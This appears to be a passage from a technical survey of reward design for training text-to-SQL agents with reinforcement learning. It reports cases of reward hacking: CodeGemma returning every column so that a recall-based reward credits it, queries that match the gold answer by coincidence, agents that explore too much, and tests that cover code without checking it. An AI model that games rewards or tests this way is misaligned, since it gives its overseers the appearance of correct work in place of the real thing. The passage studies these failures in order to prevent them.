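| Prints "Leeds" | Leeds | Leeds |

This one edit exposes both mistakes, along with the query that only prints "Leeds". A read-only interface can't block that query, but testing it on a second database can keep it from earning the reward. The tester has to choose the edit carefully, because raising York's items to 4, for example, would leave Leeds ahead and expose nothing.

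*Putting Task Expertise into RL*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes a real case in which the task was to find how much a customer spends on book orders on average. The gold query added up the prices in each order and averaged the totals, while a generated query averaged the prices of individual items. Every order in the data contained a single item, so the two averages were equal and the wrong query earned the full reward.

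### Finding data that exposes mistakes

Zhong, Yu and Klein developed a way to choose the altered databases automatically:

1. Make many near misses of the gold query, called neighbours, by changing one thing at a time, such as a number, a comparison sign or a column name.
2. Generate random databases with the same schema, and include values close to those in the gold query. If the query asks for people aged 34 or over, some rows should have ages of 33, 34 and 35.
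3. Keep a database only if it separates the gold query from a neighbour that no database kept so far has exposed.
4. Accept a model's query only if it agrees with the gold query on every database kept.

A test of this method used 1,034 questions from Spider, another standard collection, with an average of 94 neighbours per question. Checking a single database missed 5% of the neighbours, while checking 1,000 random databases missed less than 1%. Generating and filtering the databases took about a week on 16 processors, but designers can reuse the small set that remains.

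Some of the neighbours that survived were correct. For example, "more than 1" and "not equal to 1" mean the same thing when counting a group that always has at least one member. In another case, the gold query was wrong because it specified cities with populations between 160,000 and 90,000, an impossible range, so both it and its neighbour returned nothing.

An empty gold result is especially easy to match in training, because any query that runs and returns nothing earns the full reward. Yao and colleagues found many questions with empty gold results in the BIRD and Spider training sets. They removed these questions, along with those whose queries ran for more than five seconds, which cut about 1,400 questions from BIRD and 1,700 from Spider.

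### Coincidental matches during training

Thinking Machines measured how often queries are rewarded by coincidence, using VeriEQL, a program that checks whether two queries agree on all databases up to a certain size. In a pilot run that trained the open-weight model Kimi K2.6, 32.8% of the positive rewards went to queries that were not equivalent to the gold query. Such rewards persisted throughout training, according to the technical report, *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data* (2026).

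This is much higher than the 5% in the Spider experiment, partly because Zhong and colleagues divided by all wrong queries, while Thinking Machines divided by all rewarded ones. But that can't explain the whole difference. If only 5% of wrong queries passed, a model would have to be wrong about 90% of the time for a third of its rewards to be false. A model's real mistakes may be harder to detect than random edits to a gold query. VeriEQL may also reject a query because of data that the business would never have. For example, if the bookshop allowed only one item per order, averaging the item prices would be correct.

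Thinking Machines subtracted 0.2 from the reward when VeriEQL refuted a match. The effect of this penalty depends on the other attempts in the group. Under GRPO, if four attempts score 1, 1, 1 and 0.8, the refuted match (0.8) gets an advantage of −1.73, so training makes it less likely. If they score 1, 0.8, 0 and 0, its advantage is +0.77, so training still reinforces it. The penalty therefore works best on questions that the model usually gets right.

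Thinking Machines also found that a result-based reward gives the model little reason to read the notes that come with a question. One note defined "sodium-free" recipes as those with sodium equal to 0, but a generated query counted every recipe with sodium below 5, which can select the same recipes. In a pilot analysis, ignoring such notes caused 24.2% of the failures on a validation set. The company therefore required the model to turn each note into an explicit constraint and check its query against it, and penalized the model by 0.1 for not doing so.

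The model's accuracy on a corrected test set was 91.37% with both changes and 88.55% without them. The published results don't separate the effects of the two changes.

### How CodeGemma earned credit for a broad answer

Coincidental matches can be honest mistakes. In *Reinforcing Code Generation*, partial credit led to a clearer exploit. The study trained two models with 7 billion parameters, CodeGemma and SQLCoder, to answer questions about athletes. The reward added up four terms:

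- −100 if the query failed to run
- 1 if it ran
- 0 to 100 for the overlap between its result and the right answer
- 1,000 more if the result was exactly right

A correct query therefore earned 1 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,101. One question asked for the city where Shevon Jemie Lai had won the most medals, which was Kuala Lumpur. CodeGemma wrote a query that returned every column of her medal records, including all the cities. This earned 1 + 100 = 101, because the result contained the right answer and the extra material was not penalized. The query worked for other questions with only the athlete's name changed, and training kept reinforcing it.

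The overlap term behaved like recall, the share of the right answer that appears in the result. Precision is the share of the result that belongs to the right answer, so it falls as the query returns more unwanted rows. A common way to combine them is F1 = 2PR / (P + R), where P is precision and R is recall. Suppose the athlete had won medals in eight cities and the query returned only city names.

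| Result | Recall | Precision | Reward with recall | Reward with F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuala Lumpur only | 1 | 1 | 1,101 | 1,101 |
| Two cities, including Kuala Lumpur | 1 | 1/2 | 101 | 67.7 |
| All eight cities | 1 | 1/8 | 101 | 23.2 |
| One wrong city | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A reward based on recall alone does not increase when the model shortens its list from eight cities to two by removing wrong ones. F1 increases with each wrong city removed, so training can move the model gradually towards the exact answer.

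GRPO's normalisation may explain why 101 points could compete with 1,101. The study compared only two attempts per question, and when two scores differ, the normalisation always turns them into +1 and −1, however large the gap. The extra 1,000 points therefore don't change the size of the update.

Suppose one attempt lists all eight cities and the other guesses a city at random. The guess earns 1 + 1,100/8 = 138.5 on average, more than the list. But the list scores higher in seven pairs out of eight, so its average advantage is 7/8 − 1/8 = 0.75. Training can therefore favour the list despite its lower average reward. Replacing recall with F1 would not change this, because the list would still earn 23.2, compared with 1 for a wrong guess. Rewarding only exact answers would remove the list's advantage, but would give no guidance when both attempts fail.

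SQLCoder did not develop the exploit under the same reward. The study doesn't explain why, but SQLCoder may have rarely or never generated such a broad query. It also had more ordinary mistakes to fix, since 25.43% of its test queries failed to run before training, compared with 11.07% of CodeGemma's. The difference in exploitation could also be due to chance, because the study describes no repeated training runs.

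The paper also does not report how often CodeGemma used the exploit. The test scores suggest that the exploit did not dominate the final model's answers. After training, CodeGemma answered 49.65% of the main test questions exactly right and scored 50.38% with partial credit. The two scores were also 0.73 points apart before training. If the final model had still been returning broad results, and the test had scored them as generously as the reward did, the partial-credit score should have been far higher than the exact one. However, CodeGemma's accuracy barely improved, while SQLCoder's rose from 31.49% to 49.83%.

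### Errors that leave the reward unchanged

Some mistakes don't affect the result. Suppose an agent adds an unnecessary join to the suppliers table, and the answer stays the same. The query is slower and may break if the schema changes, but it earns the full reward.

Nair, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Blindness*, analyse what training does to such errors. They define a reward's sensitivity to an error type e as

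RES(R, e) = | E[R | e present] − E[R | e absent] |,

the difference between the average rewards of queries with and without the error. Their Reward Blindness theorem states that if this sensitivity is zero, both groups of queries have the same average advantage. Training then has no systematic tendency to make the error more or less common.

The simplest case shows why. Suppose one setting of the model controls the probability p of making the error and affects nothing else. The expected reward is

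J = p · E[R | e present] + (1 − p) · E[R | e absent].

Raising p changes J at a rate equal to the difference between the two averages. If the averages are equal, the expected reward is the same for every p, so training does not favor any value of p.

The general proof splits the training update into a part from queries with the error and a part from queries without it. If the baseline subtracted from each reward is the overall average, the advantages in each part average zero. The error rate can still change if the error tends to occur alongside something that does affect the reward. For example, if agents that add needless tables also tend to choose wrong filters, training against wrong filters may reduce needless tables too. Nair and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that the rate can drift through sampling noise.

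The simulations assume that filter errors and join errors are independent. Before training, each simulated query has a 30% chance of a filter error, which usually changes the result, and a 20% chance of a join error. When no join error changes the result, 2,000 training steps with execution reward reduce the filter-error rate to 0.4% but leave the join-error rate at 20%.

In a second simulation, 30% of join errors change the result. Nair and colleagues compare execution reward with a reward weighted half on execution and a quarter on each of two error detectors. The noisy detectors wrongly flag 20% of queries without the error and miss 10% of errors.

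| Reward | Join-error rate after 500 steps |
|---|---|
| Execution only | 5.4% |
| Execution and perfect detectors | 2.1% |
| Execution and noisy detectors | 3.3% |

The training used a simulated policy consisting of two error probabilities, not a language model. The results confirm the mathematics for independent errors, the case it was built for. They don't show how a language model would behave, since its errors are seldom independent.

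An error becomes an exploit when it helps the agent earn more reward, for instance by replacing work at which the agent might fail. Printing "Leeds" does this, because the agent cannot then choose the wrong table, date or filter. Joining the suppliers table is not yet an exploit, because it leaves the reward unchanged and training therefore does not favor it.

The sensitivity measure takes the absolute value of the difference, so a reward that favours an error can have the same sensitivity as one that punishes it. CodeGemma's reward distinguished broad queries from failed guesses very clearly, but in the wrong direction.

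Altering the data exposes only some of the errors that Nair and colleagues list. If a query reads the wrong column and that column happens to contain the right value, changing the values in the column reveals the mistake. No change to the data will reveal a needless join that never affects the result, so the designer has to penalise it separately if speed or tidiness matters.

Such penalties introduce new proxies. One proposed term rewards the share of a query's filter conditions that match at least one row, which an agent could raise by adding conditions that are always true. Nair and colleagues limit this risk by giving execution at least half the total weight, so a wrong result can't outscore a right one. But when every attempt at a question fails, GRPO still compares the attempts, and the detectors' scores alone determine which ones it reinforces.

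### What a wrong gold query rewards

Execution reward also depends on the gold query being right. Thinking Machines audited 2,500 questions sampled from BIRD's training set and found that the gold query was wrong in 52.1% of them. The question itself was flawed in 26.2%, and the accompanying note was wrong in 18.2%. Overall, 61.1% had at least one fault.

Suppose the retailer's gold query had mistakenly selected by order month instead of return month. On the altered data, that query returns Leeds, although the right answer is York. The agent then receives 0 for the correct answer and 1 for repeating the mistake. If every attempt is correct, all score 0 and the model learns nothing. If one attempt in 16 repeats the mistake, GRPO gives that attempt an advantage of about 3.9.

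A random mistake in a gold query mostly adds noise, but the model can learn a mistake that recurs across many gold queries, such as always choosing the first date column, and apply it to new questions. The model then earns reward through a flaw in the measurement, though it may have no way to tell that the gold queries are wrong.

A wrong gold query can also match the right answer by coincidence, so the figure of 52.1% is not the share of wrong rewards. On the retailer's original data, the mistaken gold query still returns Leeds, and the correct agent earns its reward. Altered databases and equivalence checkers compare a model's query with the gold query more strictly, so when the gold query is wrong, they reject correct queries more reliably. Designers therefore need to correct the gold queries before they tighten the comparison.

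Automatic filters find only some of the faults. In the first stage of the audit, OpenAI's o3 was usually right when it flagged an error (90.6% precision), but it found only 24.5% of the errors that human experts flagged. *Reasoning-SQL* (Pourreza, Talaei and colleagues, 2025) removed BIRD questions that two language models both judged incorrect, leaving 8,026 of 9,428. If those models missed as many errors as o3 did, many faulty references remained.

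Thinking Machines trained the same 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the original BIRD data and on its corrected version. Training on the corrected data improved accuracy by 16% on a cleaned BIRD test set, 12% on Spider2-SQLite and 14% on Spider2-Snow. The BIRD gain could partly reflect conventions shared by the training data and the test set, because the company also helped correct that test set. Accuracy improved nearly as much on the other two tests, which don't have this problem.

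### The dispute over partial credit

Researchers disagree about whether a wrong query should receive any reward. Supporters of partial credit argue that a binary reward treats all failures alike. *Reward-SQL* (2025) points out that a mistake in the final clause loses the credit for every correct step before it. If all attempts fail, GRPO has no differences in reward to learn from.

Yao and colleagues argue for a simple reward: 1 for a query that returns the matching result, 0.1 for one that runs but doesn't, and 0 otherwise. They report that more detailed rewards made models "lazy", pursuing short-term rewards instead of correct queries, but they give no figures for this behaviour. Their evidence consists of accuracy comparisons with models that other teams trained.

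Pourreza and colleagues instead add up six rewards. A correct result has a weight of 3 and an AI judge's assessment a weight of 2. Valid syntax, the right tables and columns, similar wording to the gold query and the requested output format each have a weight of 1. In a 7-billion-parameter model, adding the rewards raised accuracy on BIRD's development set in small steps:

- 62.32% with execution reward alone
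- 62.84% with syntax added
- 63.10% with tables and columns added
- 63.75% with similar wording added
- 64.01% with all the rewards

The total gain of 1.69 points is about 26 of the 1,534 questions, and the paper reports a single score for each version. The wording reward raised the measured similarity to the gold queries by 3.92 points but accuracy by only 0.65. This shows that the model can improve much more on a proxy than on the task, though that is not hacking in itself.

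Pourreza and colleagues say they chose the weights so that no wrong query can outscore a correct one. This holds if correct queries automatically receive the judge's full 2 points, because they then score at least 7 and wrong queries score less than 6. However, the judge assesses only wrong queries. If correct queries receive no points from the judge, one with unusual wording could score little more than 5, and a wrong query that closely matches the gold query could score higher.

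The 2026 version of *Think2SQL* compares several rewards under the same conditions. Its dense reward combines the precision and recall of the cells in the result with a check on the number of rows, so it penalises the kind of broad answer that CodeGemma gave. In the best-performing form, a query that doesn't run earns 0, a properly formatted one that runs but matches poorly earns 0.1, and any other query earns its match score.

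| Study and model size | Simple reward | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues, 14 billion | 66.5% | 65.3% (model by Pourreza and colleagues) |
| Pourreza and colleagues, 7 billion | 62.3% | 64.0% |
| Papicchio and colleagues, 4 billion | 54.5% | 59.6% |

All the figures are for BIRD's development set, but only those within the second and third rows come from the same experiment. In the first row, the two teams filtered their training data differently, and Pourreza and colleagues first used another model to shorten the schema. Yao and colleagues give Pourreza and colleagues' score as 64.21%, but *Reasoning-SQL* reports that score for an untrained model that received examples of the trained model's reasoning. The trained model scored 65.31%, so using the lower figure makes Yao and colleagues' lead look larger.

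The simple reward in the third row gave credit only for exact results and correct formatting. When Papicchio and colleagues trained the same model with the reward from *Arctic-Text2SQL-R1*, it scored 56.3%. With a plain weighted sum of the dense reward and a formatting reward, it scored 55.8%. The higher score of 59.6% on BIRD therefore depended on how the reward combined its parts, as well as on partial credit.

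Model size explains some of the disagreement. Papicchio and colleagues found that the 4-billion-parameter model needed dense rewards, but they chose the exact-result reward for their final 8- and 14-billion-parameter models, which scored 58.8% and 61.3%. This makes sense if larger models find the right answer often enough to learn from it. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026) reports that simple verifiable rewards also worked well for a 32-billion-parameter model from Databricks, which reached 73.56% on BIRD's test set, compared with 71.83% for the best model by Yao and colleagues.

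Papicchio and colleagues suggest that the 0.1 minimum may encourage reward hacking in larger models. They infer this from accuracy and report no count of exploits. The arithmetic makes the concern plausible, both here and for the 0.1 in the simple reward. If only one of 16 attempts runs, GRPO gives it the same advantage of about 3.9 whether its reward is 0.1 or 1. A trivial query that always runs can therefore be reinforced as much as a correct one. Thinking Machines' penalty for coincidental matches avoids this risk because it only lowers the reward for queries that already match.

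Errors in the benchmark make the accuracy figures harder to interpret. Thinking Machines found faults in 52.8% of the questions in BIRD Mini-Dev, a smaller evaluation set. Rewarding a model for writing queries that resemble the gold query could raise its BIRD score by teaching it the annotators' habits, including their mistakes. A lead of one to three points on such data is weak evidence that either kind of reward produces better queries.

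## Rewards for exploring a database: coverage of tables and columns

An agent can earn partial credit for a nearly right result only once it has a query to run. In an unfamiliar database, much of the work comes earlier, when the agent finds out which tables and columns it needs. Some designers therefore add a coverage reward for the share of those tables and columns that the agent has reached.

In the retailer's database, the needed tables are returns, orders and customers. A program usually takes this list from the gold query, so any errors or arbitrary choices in that query affect the coverage reward. If another correct query needs only orders and customers, its coverage reward is lower because it leaves out the returns table.

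### Five scores for the same list of tables

Let G be the set of tables in the gold query and P the set that the agent names. Recall (|P ∩ G| / |G|), precision (|P ∩ G| / |P|) and F1 work for tables as they do for query results. Two other scores are common:

- Jaccard overlap, |P ∩ G| / |P ∪ G|, divides the shared tables by all the tables in either set.
- Exact match is 1 if the two sets are identical and 0 otherwise.

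| Tables that the agent names | Recall | Precision | F1 | Jaccard | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The three needed tables | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Those three and payments | 1 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Returns and customers only | 0.67 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0 |
| All twelve tables | 1 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0 |

F1 and Jaccard overlap (J) always rank proposals in the same order, because F1 = 2J / (1 + J). They differ only in the size of the gaps between proposals' scores.

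The choice of score matters most when the agent is unsure which tables a question needs. Suppose it is certain about three tables and thinks the question needs a fourth with probability p. Under recall, naming the fourth table can only help, however small p is, and the same is true of every other table. Under precision alone, the agent gains nothing by naming it and may lose points. Under F1, Jaccard overlap or exact match, naming it helps only if p is above 50%.

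Papers also define "recall" differently. *MARS-SQL* (2025) reports a recall of 97.78% on BIRD's development set, meaning the percentage of questions for which its agent found every needed column. An agent that found nine out of ten needed columns on every question would have a recall of 90% by the usual definition and 0% by this one.

Some designers subtract more for extra tables. *Distance-to-Goal Metrics*, the developer hjerpe's design notes for a database environment called SQLEnv, takes the Jaccard overlap and deducts 0.1 for each unneeded table. Naming all twelve of the retailer's tables would then score 0.25 − 0.9 = −0.65. The developer also notes that the deduction penalises an agent for looking at a departments table before it finds the employees table, though it may have a good reason to do so.

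### Tables that the agent reads, proposes and uses

A designer can calculate coverage for the tables that the agent has inspected, the tables that it proposes to use, or the tables in its final query. If an agent inspects all twelve tables in a database and then proposes only the three correct ones, its precision is 0.25 for the tables it inspected and 1 for the tables it proposed. A penalty for extra tables in the proposal therefore doesn't limit how many tables the agent inspects.

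*ReEx-SQL* (Dai, Xie and colleagues, 2025) scores the final query. Its entity reward is the share of the gold query's tables and columns that also appear in the agent's query, so it measures only recall. A query that contained all of them would still earn the full entity reward if it also joined the suppliers table unnecessarily.

The execution reward discourages such a join only if it changes the result. Nair and colleagues reanalysed published error counts for four systems that prompted a language model to write queries for BIRD. A detector for needlessly complicated joins flagged between 5.1% and 11.9% of queries, and many of the flagged queries returned the right result. Giving the entity reward only for correct results would not discourage the extra table in those queries.

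Nair and colleagues propose a separate reward for joins. The reward is the smallest number of tables that could connect the needed data, divided by the number of tables the query joins. A query that joins four of the retailer's tables when three would do scores 0.75. A query with any invalid join condition scores 0.

Despite its weakness, the entity reward was useful. When *ReEx-SQL* removed it, accuracy on BIRD fell from 60.9% to 57.8%. The paper combined the entity reward with a more heavily weighted execution reward, so adding extra tables gained little if they made the query's result wrong.

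### Why agents explore too much

Coverage counts each table once, so reading the returns table a second time adds nothing. An agent therefore cannot collect the reward endlessly, as it could by alternating between a good and a bad query. But it can always reach the maximum reward by reading everything.

Suppose the retailer's agent earns one-third of a point for each needed table that it inspects. An agent that understood the question would inspect only the three needed tables, while one that picked tables at random would have to inspect 9.75 on average to find them. With 20 turns and no penalty for using them, both earn the full coverage reward. If a single query to the database's catalogue lists every column, an agent that doesn't understand the question can cover all three tables in one turn.

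A model that exploits a coverage reward is therefore more likely to explore exhaustively or at length than to repeat itself. Potential-based shaping would remove the gain from this by taking back the coverage reward at the end of the episode, and a penalty for each turn would reduce the gain.

*ReEx-SQL* includes another reward that directly encourages prolonged exploration. This reward is 0 if the agent runs the same intermediate query twice and 1 if the final result is correct. If the result is wrong, the reward rises with the number of steps n along a sigmoid, a curve that eventually flattens. With the standard sigmoid, 1 / (1 + e⁻ⁿ), a failed attempt receives 0.73 after one step and 0.95 after three. An agent that is going to fail can therefore increase its reward by first running a few different queries, even if they are useless.

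This did no visible harm. Accuracy rose from 60.9% to 62.0% when Dai and colleagues increased the weight of the exploration reward from 0.5 to 2, and fell to 59.2% when they removed it. But the agent began with a filtered schema and had at most ten interactions, and the curve offers almost no further gain after the first few steps. An agent that starts without a schema has more reason to keep exploring.

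### TRUST-SQL: four phases and separate credit

The agent in *TRUST-SQL* has to discover the schema itself. It works in four phases:

1. Explore: it queries the database for the names of tables and columns, the links between them and the values they hold.
2. Propose: it commits to a list of tables and columns that it has verified.
3. Generate: it writes a query from that list and runs it.
4. Confirm: it submits the final query.

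The agent can return to an earlier phase, for instance to add a table after a query fails.

A pilot study with an untrained 8-billion-parameter model supports including the Propose phase. When the agent only explored and confirmed, invented tables and columns caused 26.4% of its failures. Adding the Generate phase cut that share to 14.2%, and then adding the Propose phase cut it to 2.8%. Errors in choosing among real tables and columns remained common in all three versions.

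The training program can also score the agent's proposal. A schema reward compares the latest proposal with the tables and columns in the gold query. The number of tables the agent read before making the proposal doesn't affect the reward.

The final reward is the execution reward plus 0.1 for following the protocol, and it applies to everything the model wrote. The schema reward applies only to what the model wrote up to its latest proposal. GRPO normalises each reward separately across the group, and the training program then adds the schema part with a weight of 0.25. A good search can therefore receive some credit even if the agent later writes a bad query, and the schema reward never credits the text of the query.

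### Paying for coverage only when the answer is right

The standard schema reward is coupled, which means the agent receives it only if its final query also returns the right result. With an uncoupled reward, the agent is rewarded for its proposal even if the query's result is wrong. Suppose four attempts at the question about returns end as follows, and the schema reward requires an exact match.

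| Proposal | Final query | Uncoupled reward (advantage) | Coupled reward (advantage) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three needed tables | Right | 1 (+1) | 1 (+1.73) |
| The three needed tables | None, because turns ran out | 1 (+1) | 0 (−0.58) |
| Those three and payments | Right | 0 (−1) | 0 (−0.58) |
| Returns and customers only | Wrong | 0 (−1) | 0 (−0.58) |

The uncoupled reward reinforces the exploration in the attempt that never produced a query, while the coupled reward discourages it. Neither reinforces the exploration in the attempt that answered correctly after proposing an extra table. The final reward also applies to the exploration, so it partly corrects both problems.

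Coupling matters more when every attempt fails. If all four submit wrong queries that run, their final rewards are equal and cancel out, so an uncoupled schema reward alone distinguishes them. Training then improves their proposals without improving their answers. A coupled reward is 0 for all four and has no effect.

The researchers compared three schema rewards and varied the schema reward's weight. The graded version gives no reward unless the proposal includes every needed table and column. If it does, the reward is between 0.1 and 1, depending on precision.

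| Reward during training | Accuracy on BIRD | Average turns |
|---|---|---|
| Final reward only | 60.9% | – |
| Schema reward added to the final reward, without separate credit | 58.7% | – |
| Exact match, uncoupled | 52.7% | 6.71 |
| Exact match, coupled | 64.5% | 5.64 |
| Graded, coupled | 64.0% | 5.03 |
| Exact match, coupled, weight reduced to 0.125 | 64.0% | – |
| Exact match, coupled, weight raised to 0.375 | 54.2% | Sharp increase |

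Compared with training without any schema reward, the uncoupled reward lowered the agent's accuracy by 8.2 percentage points, while the coupled reward raised it by 3.6 points. *TRUST-SQL* reports a 9.9% relative improvement over standard GRPO, but this is measured against the version that scored 58.7%. The relative improvement over training on the final reward alone is 5.9%.

Exact match's half-point lead over the graded reward is about eight questions out of 1,534. The paper reports no repeated training runs for these comparisons, so the lead could easily be chance. The graded version also needed fewer turns, which might make it the better choice where each query takes a lot of time or compute.

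### Whether the uncoupled agent exploited its reward

The paper concludes that uncoupling gives the agent an incentive to explore redundantly. The turn count fits this explanation, but the form of the reward complicates it. Under exact match, an agent gains nothing by naming every table, so extra exploration raises the schema reward only if it makes the proposal more accurate. An agent could still spend its turns perfecting the proposal and neglect the query, since the schema reward doesn't depend on finishing the task.

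If the agent were exploiting the schema reward, that reward should have risen while accuracy fell. The published comparison includes only accuracy and the number of turns, which aren't enough to distinguish exploitation from poor training.

Two other failures suggest that incentives aren't the whole explanation. When the researchers raised the weight of the schema reward to 0.375, the agent kept exploring and its accuracy collapsed, even though the reward was coupled. An agent with a coupled reward gets nothing for exploring unless it ends with a correct query, so it had no incentive to explore indefinitely. Raising the turn limit from 8 to 10 improved accuracy, but at 12 the agent took far more turns and its accuracy dropped sharply.

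One possible cause is that the schema reward reinforces all the exploration before a successful proposal, including unnecessary steps. If the schema reward has a high weight or the turn limit is high, the agent may learn to explore for too long. That would be a failure of credit assignment (dividing credit among steps) rather than reward hacking, because the agent ends up with less reward.

Long exploration can also occur without any coverage reward, so a high turn count by itself is weak evidence of exploitation. Several general-purpose models received the same four-phase instructions without being trained on the task. GLM-5.1 averaged 9.67 turns and finished within 15 turns on only 73.3% of questions, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 1.68 turns and often skipped exploration.

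Coupling may also help by putting extra weight on correct answers, which is unrelated to exploration. If every attempt proposes exactly the right tables, the uncoupled reward is the same for all of them and provides no training signal. The coupled reward is still higher for right answers than for wrong ones, so it acts as a second execution reward for the early steps.

The researchers also conclude that coupling matters more than the choice between exact and graded scoring. They tested graded scoring only with coupling, so their experiments support this only for coupled rewards. Grading could matter much more without coupling. Under their formula, a proposal that names all twelve tables earns 0.1, while one that misses a single table earns 0. If no attempt in a group did better, GRPO would strongly reinforce naming every table.

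### A graded reward without coupling

Chen, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *DualSQL*, trained an agent with a reward of this missing kind. A single model plays two roles. As a schema linker it picks the relevant tables and columns, and as a query writer it answers the question from that selection. The linker's reward doesn't depend on whether the query succeeds:

- 1 for exactly the needed tables and columns
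- 0.9 for everything needed plus extras
- 0.7 for all the needed tables but not all the columns
- half the F1 score for anything else

The reward deducts up to 0.2 from the two middle scores if precision is below 20%.

This strongly favours naming too many tables and columns. If only tables are counted, an agent that named all twelve of the retailer's tables would earn 0.9 despite a precision of 25%, while one that named only returns and customers would earn 0.4. An agent sure of three tables would do better by adding a fourth whenever the chance of needing it was above about 15%, compared with 50% under F1.

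Yet the 8-billion-parameter version of the trained linker reached 93.1% precision and 90.0% recall on BIRD's development set, and found everything needed on 65.8% of questions. It could have earned at most 0.7 on each of the others, so its average reward was at most 0.90, even if all its complete selections were exact. An agent that always included everything needed would have earned 0.9 on every question with a precision of just 20%. Training did not lead the linker to exploit this flaw in the reward.

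The linker received the complete schema at the start and averaged only 1.26 tool calls per question, so it had little exploration to prolong. If the untrained model usually selected a few tables, GRPO would also have had few very broad selections to reinforce. When one attempt was exact, it scored 0.1 higher than the broad ones, and normalisation enlarges that small difference. These explanations are plausible, but Chen and colleagues did not test them.

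Their result weakens any general claim that uncoupled coverage rewards cause exploitation, but it doesn't settle what would happen in *TRUST-SQL*'s setting, where the agent has to use turns to find the schema. Designers who worry about broad selections can penalise them more heavily. *Schema-R1* (2025), for example, sets a maximum penalty as well as a maximum reward for the tables its model selects.

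### A practitioner's report of endless exploration

SQLEnv provides a small, informal example of an agent that explored without answering. The agent starts with only the table names and has 15 steps to describe tables, view sample rows, run queries and submit an answer. hjerpe trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model, much smaller than the others in this section, and tested it on 50 questions at a time.

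The published post, *SQLEnv*, reports that progress rewards with a cumulative cap caused the agent to explore endlessly and never answer. According to the developer's working notes, such caps depend on the attempt's history, so the guarantee of potential-based shaping no longer holds.

This is one developer's observation, without a measured rate or a controlled comparison. The notes by hjerpe, in *Blog Material*, summarise nine training runs but don't link the failure to any of them. In the fifth run, the model only described tables and never queried them, which looks similar to this failure. hjerpe attributes that behaviour to the supervised examples, about half of which were requests to describe a table, and to a penalty that kept the model close to those examples.

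The reward makes the reported failure plausible for a weak model. A wrong answer earns 0 and ends the attempt, while successful exploration earns a little at almost every step. Before training, the model answered at most one question in 50 correctly, so answering would rarely have earned anything. Under a cap, though, an agent could earn more by exploring up to the cap and then guessing than by never answering, since a wrong guess doesn't reduce its reward. If the report is accurate, the model had probably settled on a habit that reliably earned reward early in training.

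In a baseline from the same notes, an agent that acted at random earned an average reward of 0.247 without answering any questions correctly, while one that always ran the gold query earned 1.168. In one recorded attempt, the random agent described the same table five times and earned 0.015 each time, because the reward was not limited to once per table and the penalty for repetition covered only duplicate queries.

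Even so, the trained agent did not learn to waste steps. It averaged about four steps per question and answered roughly 30% correctly. A correct answer earns 1, while exploration can earn at most about 0.3 according to the notes, which may explain why the agent favored answering once it was able to.

### When the agent reads the whole schema at once

The clearest case of exhaustive exploration comes from *TRUST-SQL*, which normally trains the model on examples of good exploration, written by stronger models, before starting reinforcement learning. Without that first stage, the agent learned to request every table and column in its first turn. It finished in about four actions, the fewest possible for an agent that has to use all four phases.

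| Training of the 4-billion-parameter model | Accuracy on BIRD | Accuracy on Spider |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised examples only | 46.2% | 66.7% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 59.9% | 79.6% |
| Both | 64.9% | 82.8% |

The researchers call this reward hacking and describe the accuracy as largely illusory, because the agent avoided the exploration they wanted to teach. However, the agent earned its reward by reading the schema and writing queries, without faking anything, and it got more queries right than the model trained only on examples of careful exploration. The coupled schema reward also required it to narrow what it read to an exact proposal.

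Reading the whole schema does not seem to have lowered the agent's accuracy much either. In another experiment, the researchers gave the fully trained agents the complete schema at the start. Accuracy on BIRD fell from 64.9% to 64.8% for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 65.8% to 65.5% for the 8-billion-parameter one. The smaller agent also needed fewer turns, 4.23 instead of 5.89. The five-point gap between 59.9% and 64.9% is therefore more likely due to the missing supervised training than to reading the whole schema.

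Whether this counts as reward hacking depends on what the designer wanted. For someone who needs answers from a database of twelve tables, reading all the column names first is sensible, much like the shortcut through two tables instead of three. *TRUST-SQL* aimed for an agent that could handle databases whose schemas are too large to read at once. Judged by that goal, the agent exploited a gap in the training environment, where the databases were small enough to read in full and reading carried no penalty.

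The schema reward scored the proposal and the execution reward scored the answer, so neither depended on how much the agent had read. Supervised training taught the agent a different habit but did not change the incentive. To encourage selective reading, a designer could subtract reward for each column that the database returns, or train on databases that don't fit in the agent's context.

Such a penalty would need careful design, because useful exploration involves more than reading table and column names. One BIRD question asks for the phone numbers of directly funded charter schools that opened after the start of 2000. Without a schema, the agent looked up the table definitions, checked which values the funding column contained, and filtered for "Directly funded". When the researchers supplied the full schema, the same model skipped that check, left the funding column out of its query,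 and returned the phone numbers of all charter schools that had opened since then. The second attempt still had complete coverage as measured by the column names the model had read.

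## Rewards for covering code, sources and new states

Rewards for covering code, sources or new states have the same weakness as rewards for covering columns, because an agent can reach an item without using or checking it. How much this matters depends on what the agent is covering.

### A test that runs every line and checks nothing

Software engineers have long measured how much of a program their tests run. Line coverage is the share of lines the tests run. Branch coverage is the share of decision outcomes they reach, where each "if" has two outcomes.

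Suppose the retailer has a function that calculates refunds. It starts with a refund of £0, changes it to the full price if the customer returns the item within 30 days, and outputs the result. A test with a return after 10 days runs every line but takes only one of the two branches. Adding a test with a return after 40 days brings branch coverage to 100%.

Neither figure depends on what the tests do with the output. If the tests only check that an output exists, the function could refund twice the price and still pass. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) describes a tool at Meta that accepts an AI-written test only if it builds, passes reliably and increases coverage. A test that runs a previously uncovered line but checks nothing can meet all three conditions.

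Rahman, Canbaz and Hossain (2026), in *Covered Is Not Checked*, measured how often real tests have this problem. They forced each covered decision to go the other way and reran the tests that reached it. Across 11 open-source Java projects, no test failed for 18.2% of the 32,944 covered outcomes. In one method, which describes a command-line option in words, the tests covered all eight outcomes but still passed after seven of the eight changes, because they checked only that the description existed and began with a fixed phrase.

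The projects' own developers wrote these tests, so tests can cover code without checking it properly even when no agent is exploiting a reward. Of the 22 missed changes the researchers examined, only two needed a stronger check, while 11 needed a different input. Eight made no difference to the relevant result, and one was an artefact of the measurement.

### Counting the bugs that tests catch

Mutation score is the share of deliberately inserted bugs that the tests catch. Each altered copy of the program is a mutant, and a test catches it by passing on the original and failing on the copy. Suppose an engineer makes five mutants of the refund function:

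- it refuses returns on day 30
- it gives refunds only after day 30
- it accepts returns on day 31
- it starts with a refund of £1 instead of £0
- it refunds twice the price

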